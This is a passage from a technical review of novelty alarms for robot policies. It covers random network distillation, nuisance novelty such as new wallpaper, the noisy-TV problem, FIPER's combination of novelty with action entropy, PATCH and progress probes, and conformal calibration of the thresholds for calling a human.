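where $E$ holds the states experienced so far. If $D$ compares whole images, the room with the new wallpaper is novel, although the robot's regret there is zero. If $D$ compares only the cups, the table and the arm, the dissimilarity is zero and the room is not novel at all.

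Boult and colleagues call a novelty with almost no regret a managed novelty. They reserve "nuisance novelty" for cases where the regrets computed from the world and from the observations clearly disagree. For example, a system may have to report changes in an object that it cannot see. The missing report then adds to the world regret but not to the observation regret. *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, a set of slides by Scheirer, a co-author of the framework, uses the term more loosely, for what a detector produces when it is overly sensitive to all novelty. The wallpaper is a nuisance in this looser sense because it is a real change in the input that does not affect how well the system does its task.

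An alarm shouldn't treat a change as harmless just because the regret is zero, since the system can still fail. In the framework's main example, a cart has to keep a pole upright by pushing left or right. If a sideways force on the cart is stronger than the cart's own push, the pole falls whatever the cart does. Every action then has the same loss, so the regret is zero. The alarm should use the loss itself, or the regret compared with what a human could do, since a human might be able to catch the pole.

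### Stable changes and noise

The new wallpaper looks the same in every image, so the score falls if the designer adds images of the redecorated room to the training data and retrains the predictor, which then learns the random target's values for those images. An exploring agent's predictor learns them automatically because it keeps training on whatever the agent visits. If an alarm's predictor was trained only once, before deployment, the wallpaper keeps raising the score until someone retrains it.

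A television showing static differs because every frame is a new random pattern. Exploring agents tend to get stuck in front of such a source, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. RND's fixed target removes one cause of this problem, but the predictor still almost never sees the same frame of static twice. The next frame gets a low novelty score only if the predictor has learned to match the target over the whole region that static images occupy. If each frame consisted of only ten numbers, each either high or low, there would be 1,024 possible frames, and with twenty numbers there would be more than a million.

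Jeong and colleagues say that a better-designed target does not by itself eliminate the noisy-TV problem. In their analysis, the score stays high wherever the target varies in directions that are hard for the predictor to learn, whether those directions matter for the task or are pure noise.

The effect of noise on a novelty alarm depends on when the noise starts. If a camera sensor begins to fail after training, the noise causes false alarms. If the noise was already in the familiar data, it raises the scores of ordinary inputs, so the designer has to set a higher threshold and the alarm will miss some real novelty.

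### How noise makes one state look like many

Jeong and colleagues also calculate how strongly noise affects the random target. They write an observation as $x = (z, \xi)$, where $z$ is the part that matters for the task and $\xi$ consists of $q$ independent noise values with standard deviation $\sigma$. The target is the random Fourier target with bandwidth $\alpha$, whose values at two inputs are nearly unrelated once the inputs are much more than $\alpha$ apart. The formula concerns two observations of the same state $z$ with fresh noise in each, and it follows in three steps:

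1. In each noise coordinate, the difference between the two observations is Gaussian with variance $2\sigma^2$.
2. The target's correlation between the observations is a product with one factor $\exp(-(\xi_j - \xi_j')^2/2\alpha^2)$ per coordinate. The average of each factor is $(1 + 2\sigma^2/\alpha^2)^{-1/2}$.
3. The coordinates are independent, so the averages multiply.

The expected similarity is therefore

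$$\mathbb{E}\big[k_\alpha\big] = \left(1 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-q/2}.$$

| Noise coordinates | $\sigma = 0.1\alpha$ | $\sigma = 0.5\alpha$ | $\sigma = \alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 1$ | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| $q = 10$ | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| $q = 100$ | 0.37 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With ten noise coordinates, noise at a tenth of the bandwidth has little effect, but noise equal to the bandwidth makes two views of the same state almost unrelated. With a hundred noise coordinates, even noise at a tenth of the bandwidth has a large effect.

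If the predictor has learned only the target's average over the noise in each state, these similarities determine the novelty scores. The remaining error is the target's variance around that average, which is 1 minus the expected similarity when the target's own variance is 1. With $q = 10$, a familiar state then scores 0.09 at $\sigma = 0.1\alpha$ and 0.996 at $\sigma = \alpha$. An input whose target value is unrelated to everything in the training data scores at least 1, so at $\sigma = \alpha$ a familiar state looks almost as novel as that input. This estimate is pessimistic, because a predictor with enough data can also learn some of the noise's effect.

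A longer bandwidth suppresses the noise, but it also suppresses real differences. Suppose $q = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, and compare two views of one state with views of two states that are a distance of 1 apart in $z$:

| Bandwidth $\alpha$ | Similarity, same state | Similarity, states 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.906 | 0.901 |

With a bandwidth of 1, all observations look unrelated, even those of the same state, and with a bandwidth of 10 they all look alike. The bandwidth in between hardly helps, since the gap between the two columns never exceeds about 0.02 at any bandwidth. This happens because a single number sets the target's sensitivity to both the state and the noise.

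Choosing the bandwidth from the data does not avoid the problem. Jeong and colleagues suggest starting with half the median distance between training inputs. If there are many noise coordinates and they account for a share $f$ of the typical squared distance, the similarity between two views of the same state is about $e^{-2f}$. With $f = 0.5$, that is 0.37. If a puddle on the floor adds another 1% of the typical squared distance, the similarity drops to 0.36, a change too small for any threshold to detect reliably. A designer who knows which directions are noise can give them a separate bandwidth in the target, but that knowledge has to come from outside the formula.

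### Preventing collapse forces the features to carry the nuisance

The positive lower bi-Lipschitz bound $K_L$ that rules out collapse applies to every change in the input, relevant or not, so each change must move the features by at least $K_L$ times its size. Let an input be $(t, n)$, where $t$ is the position of the cup and $n$ is the shade of the wallpaper. The robot has practised with $t$ between 0 and 1, always with $n = 0$. The input $W = (1, 4)$ shows a familiar cup position with new wallpaper, and $C = (5, 0)$ shows a new cup position with the old wallpaper. Both are at a distance of 4 from the nearest training input, $(1, 0)$.

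| Encoder | Best possible $K_L$ | Feature distance of $W$ | Feature distance of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(t, n)$ | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| $t$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $(t, 0.1n)$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| $(0.1t, n)$ | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

The encoder that keeps everything rules out collapse, but it places a change of wallpaper as far from the training features as a misplaced cup. The encoder that keeps only $t$ gives the distances an alarm needs here, but its lower bound is zero. Any encoder that ignores $n$ gives $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 4)$ the same features, so no positive $K_L$ satisfies the bound for that pair.

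A small positive bound is a compromise, but its size does not determine whether the compromise is a good one. The last two encoders both have $K_L = 0.1$ and satisfy the constraint equally well, but one nearly ignores the wallpaper and the other nearly ignores the cup. Training on the task usually favours the first, since the robot needs to know where the cup is.

The guarantee for residual networks is even looser. With the factors of 0.35 and 2.6 for ten blocks at $a = 0.1$, the features of both $W$ and $C$ could lie anywhere from 1.4 to 10.4 from those of $(1, 0)$, so the wallpaper could end up either farther from the training features than the cup or nearer to them.

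Overgeneralization might still keep the score low for the new wallpaper, but it could just as well hide the misplaced cup.

### Choosing which distance to preserve

The conflict disappears if the distance between inputs $(t, n)$ and $(t', n')$ is defined as $|t - t'|$. The encoder that keeps only $t$ then preserves distances exactly, with upper and lower factors of 1. The wallpaper causes no violation because $W$ and $(1, 0)$ are now at distance zero. Strictly, the distance between distinct inputs cannot be zero, but the dissimilarity functions of Boult and colleagues can be zero for distinct inputs.

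Choosing the distance takes knowledge of the task, because the same training data can require different distances for different tasks. The medical measurement and the distant planet's temperature are examples. Someone therefore has to supply the right distance, either directly or by choosing the training examples.

The designer can also misjudge which changes matter. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding this in advance, because new states may affect a task in unpredictable ways. In their pole-balancing experiment, they ran a near-optimal controller that assumed a fixed push strength in simulated worlds where the real strength was different. Over a wide range of strengths the controller balanced the pole as well as before, so the change was only a nuisance. But the weakest pushes could not counter gravity, and the strongest tipped the pole past its limit in a single push.

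Wallpaper can behave in the same way. Pale stripes do no harm, but mirrored wallpaper would show the robot a second set of cups. A distance that ignores $n$ completely would treat both as familiar. A safer choice ignores it only within the range in which the robot has been shown to work,

$$d = |t - t'| + |c(n) - c(n')|, \qquad c(n) = \max(0, |n| - 6).$$

The new wallpaper at $n = 4$ is still at distance zero, while wallpaper at $n = 10$ is at distance 4. The limit of 6 has to be found by testing the robot in rooms with different wallpaper.

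For camera images, the theorem for residual networks concerns pixel distance, and defining a different distance does not make an encoder preserve it. To use a different distance, the designer has to change the input, the training or the random target.

### Whether a good encoder learns to ignore the right things

Arguably, none of this needs doing by hand, because an encoder trained well on the task should learn to ignore wallpaper and keep information about cups. Römer and colleagues got better results from policy features than from raw images, which gives this some support.

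We can see when the objection holds in a very small model. The robot estimates the cup's position as $w_t t + w_n n$, where training sets the two weights, and a grasp succeeds if the estimate is within 1.5 of the true position. The new wallpaper changes $n$ by 4.

| Wallpaper in the training data | Weight $w_n$ after training | Shift in the estimate | Does the grasp succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same, $n = 0$ | Its random starting value, for example 0.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
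| Varies independently of $t$ | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Always matches the cup's position, $n = t$ | About 0.5 | 2 | No |

In the first row, $n$ is always zero, so the training error does not depend on $w_n$ and training leaves the weight at its random initial value. The new wallpaper therefore shifts the estimate by a random amount. The grasp still succeeds, but a random network that takes the estimate as its feature may give a high score, which is a false alarm. Weight decay would remove the false alarm by shrinking $w_n$ towards zero, but it would also suppress the response to $n$ if $n$ were something the robot ought to notice.

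The objection concerns the second row, where the training data contain the variation, the labels do not depend on it, and the encoder learns to ignore it. In the third row, the encoder learns to rely on the wallpaper. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data, and training from weights near zero gives them about equal values. New wallpaper then harms the predictions, so an alarm would be justified.

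So an encoder learns the right invariances for the kinds of variation in its training data. Whoever collects the data decides what kinds to include, and this is again a judgement about the task. Small data sets severely limit the choice. The ten familiar runs that Römer and colleagues had for each physical robot task are unlikely to include many different rooms.

Pretraining on a large, varied image collection teaches an encoder to ignore more kinds of change, but the pretraining objective determines which ones. An encoder pretrained to recognise objects under any lighting suits a robot that handles cups much better than a system that inspects lamps in a factory. Pretraining also doesn't prevent the opposite error, feature collapse, in which the encoder has learned to ignore a difference that turns out to matter.

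### What detectors do when the change is harmless

The pole-balancing experiment also measured how much a novelty signal responds to harmless changes. Boult and colleagues defined dissimilarity as the error of a controller that uses the old physics to predict the next observation in the new world. This error grew steadily as the push strength moved away from the value the controller assumed, and it also grew with a sideways force on the cart. A threshold on the error would therefore flag both changes, although the controller's performance fell gradually with the sideways force and stayed level over most push strengths.

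The most detailed results come from a three-dimensional version of the task. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) put the cart in a walled arena with balls flying around it. At each step, the controller received 37 to 73 numbers for positions and velocities, and no images. The novelty detector derived 64 quantities from these numbers, such as the largest ball speed and the error in predicting the cart's next position. For each quantity, it fitted a distribution to the most extreme values from 3,000 ordinary trials, then added up the evidence over quantities and over time.

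One team designed the changes, and a second team built the controller and the detector without knowing what the changes were. There were four kinds of change, each with three difficulty levels and 30 runs per level. The table shows averages across the three levels. Performance is the share of the 200 time steps for which the pole stayed up.

| Change in the world | Detector reported novelty | Control statistically normal | Performance |
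|---|---|---|---|
| New balls, for example of another number or size | 100% | 93% | 0.74 |
| New ball movements, for example attacks on the cart | 100% | 46% | 0.47 |
| New relations between objects | 3% | 99% | 0.87 |
| New interactions between balls | 1% | 98% | 0.90 |

The first row shows the wallpaper problem. If a human had been called for every report, 93% of the calls about new balls would have concerned a controller that was still working normally by the paper's standard. That standard is lenient, since it counts control as normal if the failure rate is within two standard deviations of its usual value. With the hardest new balls, performance fell to 0.64, yet 88% of the trials still counted as normal. The true share of unnecessary calls was therefore probably lower than 93%, though it is hard to say by how much.

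The paper reports no false positives for this detector, but it counts a false positive only when the detector reports novelty before the world has changed. It counts a report of a harmless change as a success. The control column also matters when using such results to build an alarm, because a detector with a perfect detection rate can still have a very high rate of needless alarms.

The detector appears to do better in the last two rows, where it raised no alarm and the controller did not need help, but the harmlessness of the changes was not why it stayed silent. Boult and colleagues suspect that it missed the interactions because it pooled the measurements of all the balls, which erased any pattern between one ball and another. They think the effect of the changed relations may also have been smaller than their simulator's noise. The detector would presumably also have missed a dangerous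 change that showed up only in the pattern between balls.

The authors classify these two kinds of change as nuisance novelties, treat the low detection rates as a shortcoming, and conclude that it can be useful to monitor things that do not seem to matter. The abstract's claim that the system detects many nuisance novelties also does not fit well with the 3% and 1% detection rates. The authors' view makes sense for a test that rewards detection for its own sake. But where each report takes up a person's time, monitoring more quantities will also produce more reports of harmless changes.

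This detector was not a random prior, and its input, a list of positions and speeds, is far simpler than a camera image. For images, *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* provides the closest evidence, a detector that scored near chance at telling new classes from familiar images with altered colour and lighting. At an AUROC of 0.50, a threshold that catches 80% of the batches with new classes would typically flag about 80% of the recoloured familiar batches too. Because the same detector looks excellent when the familiar images are clean, a test set for an alarm needs familiar inputs with harmless changes as well as clean ones.

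## Separating harmless novelty from novelty that threatens the task

A novelty score cannot distinguish a harmless change, such as new wallpaper, from one that threatens the task, such as a misplaced cup, unless the designer supplies some information about the task. The trained policy is the easiest source of that information.

### Letting the policy's features decide

If the random network takes the policy's features as input, the designer does not have to list the harmless changes in advance, because a change that the encoder discards cannot raise the score. However, the score also misses anything the encoder wrongly discards.

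Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, describe a policy that ignored changes relevant to its task. The policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot movements. After fine-tuning on simulated tasks, it was told to put a named fruit on a plate. When they changed the fruit in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten runs. When they instead swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object, it grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 runs. The policy seems to have memorized the layout of the scene.

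The network still encoded the instruction, though. A linear probe on an intermediate layer responded to the changed instructions once the probe's training data included some. A policy's features can therefore hold information that doesn't affect its actions, and harmless changes to that information will still raise a novelty score.

### Separate bandwidths for the task and the nuisance

For designers who can tell task directions from nuisance directions, Jeong and colleagues propose a random Fourier target with two bandwidths in place of one. Its covariance is

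$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\alpha_z^2} - \frac{\lVert \xi-\xi'\rVert^2}{2\alpha_\xi^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is the part of the input that matters and $\xi$ is the nuisance. A small $\alpha_z$ keeps the target sensitive to the task, and a large $\alpha_\xi$ suppresses the noise.

In the earlier example with ten noise coordinates, no single bandwidth could make two views of the same state more similar than two different states by more than about 0.02. With separate bandwidths of $\alpha_z = 0.5$ for the state and $\alpha_\xi = 10$ for the noise, two views of the same state have a similarity of 0.91, and two different states have a similarity of 0.12.

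An easy way to build this target is to divide the task coordinates by $\alpha_z$ and the nuisance coordinates by $\alpha_\xi$, then use an ordinary Fourier target with bandwidth 1. The predictor should take the same rescaled input. Otherwise its output may vary with the nuisance coordinates and raise the score even though the target hardly changes.

The nuisance bandwidth should stay finite so that an extreme nuisance change can still trigger an alarm. If new wallpaper shifts one nuisance coordinate by 4, the target's similarity to its old value is still 0.92, but it falls to 0.01 if mirrored wallpaper shifts the coordinate by 30.

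The hard part is finding the directions. Jeong and colleagues suggest side information, repeated observations, controlled augmentations or representations that already ignore the nuisance, but they did not test any of these. With repeated observations, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Record each of many scenes several times without changing anything in it.
2. For each direction in the input or feature space, measure the variance between recordings of the same scene and the variance over all recordings.
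3. Treat a direction as nuisance if the first variance is nearly as large as the second.

A direction with a variance of 0.9 within scenes and 1.0 overall is mostly noise, while one with a variance of 0.04 within scenes and 4 overall mostly reflects differences between scenes. But if all the recordings come from one room, the wallpaper never changes, so this method cannot identify it as a nuisance. Augmentation can, if the designer repaints the background of each image and treats the original and the copy as two views of one scene. The designer must again judge that the background doesn't matter. Some directions also reflect both harmless and task-relevant differences, since a dark patch on the floor may be a shadow or a puddle.

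### FIPER: adding a signal about the actions

Neither approach uses the policy's planned actions, which largely determine whether a novelty is harmful. FIPER, a robot system by Römer and colleagues, combines RND on the policy's features with a measure of how uncertain the actions are.

The policies that FIPER monitors generate actions with diffusion or flow matching. Both techniques turn random noise into a sample, so the same camera image can lead to different actions. Each sample is a chunk of 8 or 16 future steps. The robot carries out the first 4 or 8 and then samples again. The action-chunk entropy measures how much the samples disagree:

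1. Draw between 30 and 256 chunks for the current observation.
2. For each future step, convert the sampled actions into positions of the robot's hand, and divide the space into cells. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in successful runs.
3. Compute the share $p_c$ of samples in each cell $c$ and the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$.
4. Add up the entropies over the steps of the chunk.

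Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because a task often has several good solutions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and half of its samples go 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit because the samples fall into two cells. If the robot is instead unsure what to do, and its samples spread evenly over eight neighbouring 1 cm cells, the variance is only about 5 cm² but the entropy is 3 bits.

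The RND half of FIPER uses a target with four layers and a predictor with six. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises the alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time.

Both high novelty and high entropy are required because either one can have a harmless cause. For example, if demonstrators moved inconsistently at some point in the task, the samples scatter there even in successful runs. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and it also weakens the entropy signal, because a designer who sets the threshold from such runs has to set it higher.

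### Five tasks and four groups of runs

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two physical tasks, and changed the objects to provoke failures.

| Task | What changed | Familiar runs, success rate | Shifted runs, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | Block sizes, box positions | 100, 89% | 300, 57% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | Block sizes, target position | 200, 60% | 600, 36% |
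| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | Its size and shape | 150, 40% | 150, 29% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (physical) | The rope's position and rotation | none | 20, 50% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (physical) | The chair's starting position | none | 20, 67% |

These success rates show why detecting novelty is not enough. In block sorting, a detector that flagged every shifted run and no familiar one would catch 129 of 140 failures but raise false alarms on 171 of 260 successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, would be 0.63, compared with 0.5 for flagging everything.

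The simulated runs fall into four groups, according to whether they succeeded or failed and whether the setup was familiar or shifted. A useful score should be higher for familiar failures than for shifted successes. On average, both the RND score and the entropy were higher for the familiar failures, and the gap was wider for RND than for two other detectors that use only the observations. A likely reason is that "familiar" describes only the objects at the start. The RND predictor trains on successful runs, so a block that has fallen off the table is unlike its training data even if the block has the usual size.

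The table gives balanced accuracy. The first column is the imaginary detector of shifts, calculated from the success rates above.

| Task | Flag every shifted run | RND alone | Entropy alone | Both (FIPER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| T-shaped block | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | – | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
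| Average | – | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On average, RND alone caught 89% of failures and raised no alarm on 45% of successes. Entropy alone caught 92% of failures and raised no alarm on 56% of successes, and combining the two changed these figures to 92% and 65%. So even with the policy's own features, RND raised false alarms on more than half of the successful runs.

Entropy accounts for most of the performance in these results. Adding RND to it gained at most 0.01 on the simulated tasks, which had 300 to 800 test runs each. Nearly all of the average gain of 0.04 comes from the chair task, where the share of successful runs not flagged as failures rose from 60% to 93%. That task had only 20 runs, about 13 of them successful, so the improvement amounts to four or five runs. The published standard deviations cover five random seeds and do not reflect the small number of runs.

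Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type using its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 steps. A window of 50 is longer than any run in the chair and T-shaped block tasks, so in those tasks it adds up the whole run so far. In a separate comparison with other settings held fixed, using only the current step led most methods to flag most successful runs.

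### Requiring both signals or either

The same paper compares the AND rule with an OR rule, which raises the alarm if either sum exceeds its threshold. It sets the thresholds from successful runs in three ways: one constant, a band that follows the average score over time, and a lower value set separately for each step. The warning time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed when the alarm sounded.

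| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes spared | Balanced accuracy | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Constant | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| AND | Band | 72% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| AND | Per step | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| OR | Constant | 93% | 43% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| OR | Band | 98% | 18% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| OR | Per step | 100% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Suppose 20 out of 100 runs would fail. The AND rule with per-step thresholds catches about 18 of them and raises 28 false alarms. The OR rule with a constant threshold catches 19 and warns earlier, but raises 46 false alarms. The AND rule with a band catches only 14 but raises just 13 false alarms. The two AND rules have the same balanced accuracy, so that measure doesn't help in choosing between them. Römer and colleagues consider OR a good choice where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment. In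 a warehouse, where a misplaced object does little harm and a person must check every alarm, they favour a more conservative setting. They also tried a weighted sum of the two scores, but it did no better and required tuning a weight for each task.

They give no figures for how much better RND works on features than on raw images. Their shifts changed the objects the robot had to handle, and none changed only the background, the lighting or the clutter on the table, so the results provide little evidence about pure nuisance.

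### Following the robot's path

A test with irrelevant clutter comes from Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*. Their monitor limits the alarm to the part of the image that the robot's hand is about to cross. It works in four steps:

1. From recent images, the robot's joint positions and the planned actions, a network predicts the features of each small patch of the camera image.
2. The monitor measures how unlikely the actual features are under that prediction, and ignores patches covered by the robot or by an object it is holding.
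3. It projects the planned path of the hand into the image and keeps only the patches along it.
4. It accumulates the remaining evidence over time, so that a brief disturbance does not trigger the alarm.

This uses much more task knowledge than RND, including the robot's geometry and the camera's calibration. The test used 400 short recordings from two tasks, folding a towel and putting a cup on a rack. An alarm counted as correct only if an obstacle stayed in the robot's path. RND-A is a version of RND that also reads the planned actions, and "FIPER-style" is the paper's own implementation of FIPER.

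| Monitor | False alarms, nothing changed | False alarms, irrelevant clutter | False alarms, brief obstruction | Lasting obstructions caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND-A | 2% | 8% | 20% | 32% | 0.61 |
| FIPER-style | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% | 0.82 |
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% | 0.96 |

FIPER's combination therefore still called for help on about a quarter of the recordings with harmless clutter. Different parts of PATCH handled different kinds of nuisance. Using patch changes alone gave false alarm rates of 12% on clutter and 97% on brief obstructions. Restricting them to the robot's path cut the rate on clutter to 4%, but the rate on obstructions only fell to 91%. Predicting the patches from the planned movement lowered the obstruction rate to 31%, and the full system, which also filters out the robot's own motion and accumulates evidence, lowered it to 7%.

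The comparison favours PATCH because the test judges alarms by almost the same criterion the monitor uses to raise them. A threat outside the planned path, such as a spill spreading towards the robot, would count as irrelevant until the path crossed it. The method also needs fixed cameras.

In a live test with 20 disturbances per monitor, the FIPER-style monitor signalled correctly in 16 cases but detected that the obstacle had gone in only 7, and the robot completed 6 tasks. PATCH signalled correctly in 18 cases and detected that the obstacle had gone in 18, and the robot completed 17 tasks. Anyone building an alarm that hands control to a person should therefore also test whether the score falls back after the person fixes the problem.

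### Following the task's progress

A monitor can also check whether the task is moving forward, whatever the scene looks like. Bhardwaj and colleagues train a linear probe on the policy's activations to estimate the share of the task that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The training labels come from successful runs and need no human annotation. The alarm compares the estimate with the share that should remain at that step of an average run. If runs last 100 steps on average, 0.4 should remain at step 60, so an estimate of 0.7 means the robot is 0.3 behind.

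The probe was tested on runs with noise, colour shifts, blur or blocked views, but it was not compared with RND. On tasks the monitors had not been trained on, its AUROC was 85.1%, against 71.9% for a distance in feature space and 91.7% for a classifier trained on labelled examples. The labels appear to mark corrupted runs rather than failed ones, so an alarm over a harmless colour shift would count as a correct detection.

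A later comparison by Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), *Progress Probes $P^2$*, does include RND. They collected 600 simulated runs of $\pi_{0.5}$, half of them failures, on six tasks. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones. For the last column, they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 possible splits.

| Monitor | All tasks | Tasks new to the monitor |
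|---|---|---|
| RND, from FIPER | 87.4 | 66.1 |
| Action entropy, from FIPER | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| SAFE, a classifier trained on labelled failures | 93.0 | 89.6 |

RND was better than entropy on tasks in the monitor's training data and much worse on the others. The policy had trained on all six tasks, so the held-out tasks were new only to the monitor. Presumably RND then gave high scores to successful and failed runs alike. A random-prior alarm measures how familiar an input is relative to the alarm's own training data, which may cover only a small part of what the policy has learned. If someone adds a task for the robot, the predictor also needs training on successful runs of that task.

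The progress probe's headline AUROC is 78.8% in simulation and 78% on six physical tasks, so it does not clearly beat RND on familiar tasks. However, it needs no examples of failure and adds almost no computation. *FIERCE* (2026), which trains a separate evaluator to estimate both progress and the risk of failure, reports an AUROC of 69.3% on held-out tasks from only the first half of each run. The best of its baselines, which included an adapted RND detector, reached 65.4%. Early warning on unfamiliar tasks remains difficult for all of these methods.

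### When the policy is confident and wrong

The AND rule can miss harmful novelty when the policy's entropy is low. Suppose a robot has only ever cleared empty cups, and someone leaves a full one on the table. The dark surface of the coffee raises the novelty score, but the policy treats the cup like an empty one, so its sampled grasps nearly coincide and the entropy stays low. The rule raises no alarm, and the robot spills the coffee onto the table.

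Such failures were a minority in the tests of Römer and colleagues, since entropy alone caught 92% of failures on average, though only 76% on block sorting. In the tests of Zhou and colleagues, RND-A missed about two-thirds of the lasting obstructions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a policy's confidence in its actions can remain stable even when an obstacle enters its path.

Switching to OR would catch the coffee cup but cause the false alarms shown above. A compromise is to use two novelty thresholds and sound the alarm if novelty passes the lower one while entropy is high, or if it passes the upper one, whatever the entropy. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, wallpaper that scores 0.5 causes no alarm as long as the actions are certain, but a full cup that scores 0.9 causes one even if they are. Separate bandwidths also help because they lower the scores of harmless changes, keeping them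 further below the upper threshold.

No combination of FIPER's two signals helps if the encoder maps a new input to the same features as a familiar one. The policy then samples the same actions as it would for the familiar input, so both the entropy and the novelty score are low. Detecting the new input requires a second random network on the raw image or a signal from outside the policy.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats confident failure as a separate category. Its monitor, Sentinel, detects erratic behaviour from changes in the distribution of actions over time. To detect a policy that consistently takes actions that don't solve the task, it uses a vision-language model to judge progress from camera images. This detects failures as they happen but does not predict them, so it would notice the spilled coffee too late. It is more useful for a robot that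 keeps pushing against a locked drawer.

Estimated progress can also look normal while the robot does the wrong thing. Bhardwaj and colleagues' first probe gave almost the same progress estimates for the changed fruit instructions as for the original ones. Once the probe was retrained on changed instructions at a later layer, its estimates correctly showed no progress for them, but its fit to normal progress fell from an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.33. The researchers did not measure action entropy in these runs, but they describe the policy as competent and directed, so entropy would probably have stayed low. An alarm for a robot that follows instructions therefore needs a separate check that the robot is reaching for the object named in the instruction.

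## Setting the threshold at which the human is called

Whatever signals an alarm uses, someone must set the thresholds for calling a human. Römer and colleagues set FIPER's two thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of successful runs to limit how often the alarm sounds in later successful runs.

### Conformal calibration on ten scores

Suppose a robot has completed a task ten times, and the highest novelty score in each run was, in increasing order,

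0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.52.

Only the highest score matters, because the alarm sounds as soon as one score in a run exceeds the threshold. The calibration then takes three steps:

1. Choose $\delta$, the acceptable probability of a false alarm in a successful run, for example 0.2.
2. Add one to the number of runs, multiply by $1-\delta$, and round up. Here $11 \times 0.8 = 8.8$, which rounds up to 9.
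3. Use the score in that position as the threshold. The ninth score is 0.41.

If the next successful run comes from the same distribution as these ten, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. The alarm sounds only if that score ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the novelty score.

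With $\delta = 0.1$, step 2 gives 10, so the threshold is 0.52 and the probability of a false alarm is 1/11. With $\delta = 0.05$, step 2 gives 11, but there is no eleventh score, so ten runs are too few for a 5% limit. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

The limit also holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. The threshold of 0.52 has an actual false alarm rate above 20% if all ten runs came from the lowest-scoring 80% of successful runs, which happens with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

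### FIPER's three thresholds

| Threshold | How FIPER computes it | Limits false alarms to $\delta$? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Ranks the highest score of each run, as above | Yes |
| Band | Averages the scores at each step over some of the runs, ranks the largest deviations from that average in the other runs, and adds the chosen deviation to the average | Yes |
| Per step | Takes a quantile of the scores at each step separately | No |

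The per-step threshold doesn't guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate over a whole run, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If 10% of successful runs exceeded the threshold at each of ten independent steps, 65% would set off the alarm at least once. Scores at neighbouring steps are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but it can still exceed 10%. FIPER's best overall results came from this threshold.

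Requiring both of FIPER's signals preserves the guarantee, because the combined alarm can sound only when the RND alarm does. If either signal alone can raise the alarm, the probability of a false alarm can be as high as $2\delta$.

The small calibration sets weaken the guarantee further. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten values of $\delta$ from 1% to 10%, but each physical task had only ten calibration runs. With so few runs, the theorem gives a finite constant threshold only at the 10% setting. The band needs even more runs, because only some of them supply the deviations. If five of ten do, the lowest possible $\delta$ is 1/6, about 17%.

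A constant threshold suits tasks whose steps can vary in order or timing. The other two thresholds compare each score with scores from the same time step in earlier runs, so a robot that grasps an object only at the second attempt can look abnormal for the rest of the run.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds for successful runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and only if the predictor did not train on those runs. Römer and colleagues trained and calibrated on the same runs. They report that this worked well, but a predictor usually makes smaller errors on its training inputs than on new ones, so the threshold tends to be too low.

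In their tests, the combined alarm sounded in 13% of successful runs with the constant threshold and in 16% with the band, although $\delta$ was never above 10%. They attribute the excess to the shifted runs in the tests and suggest that separate, larger calibration sets might help. New wallpaper can push the score of every successful run over the threshold. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the calibration runs all showed the old wallpaper.

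The theorem does not bound the rate of missed novelty, because doing so would require data from failures. Suppose an encoder has collapsed and gives every image the same features. Every image then gets the same score, no score exceeds the threshold, and the false alarm rate is zero. This alarm passes calibration at any $\delta$ that the number of runs allows, but it never calls the human. An encoder that gives only some dangers the same features as familiar inputs can also pass calibration.

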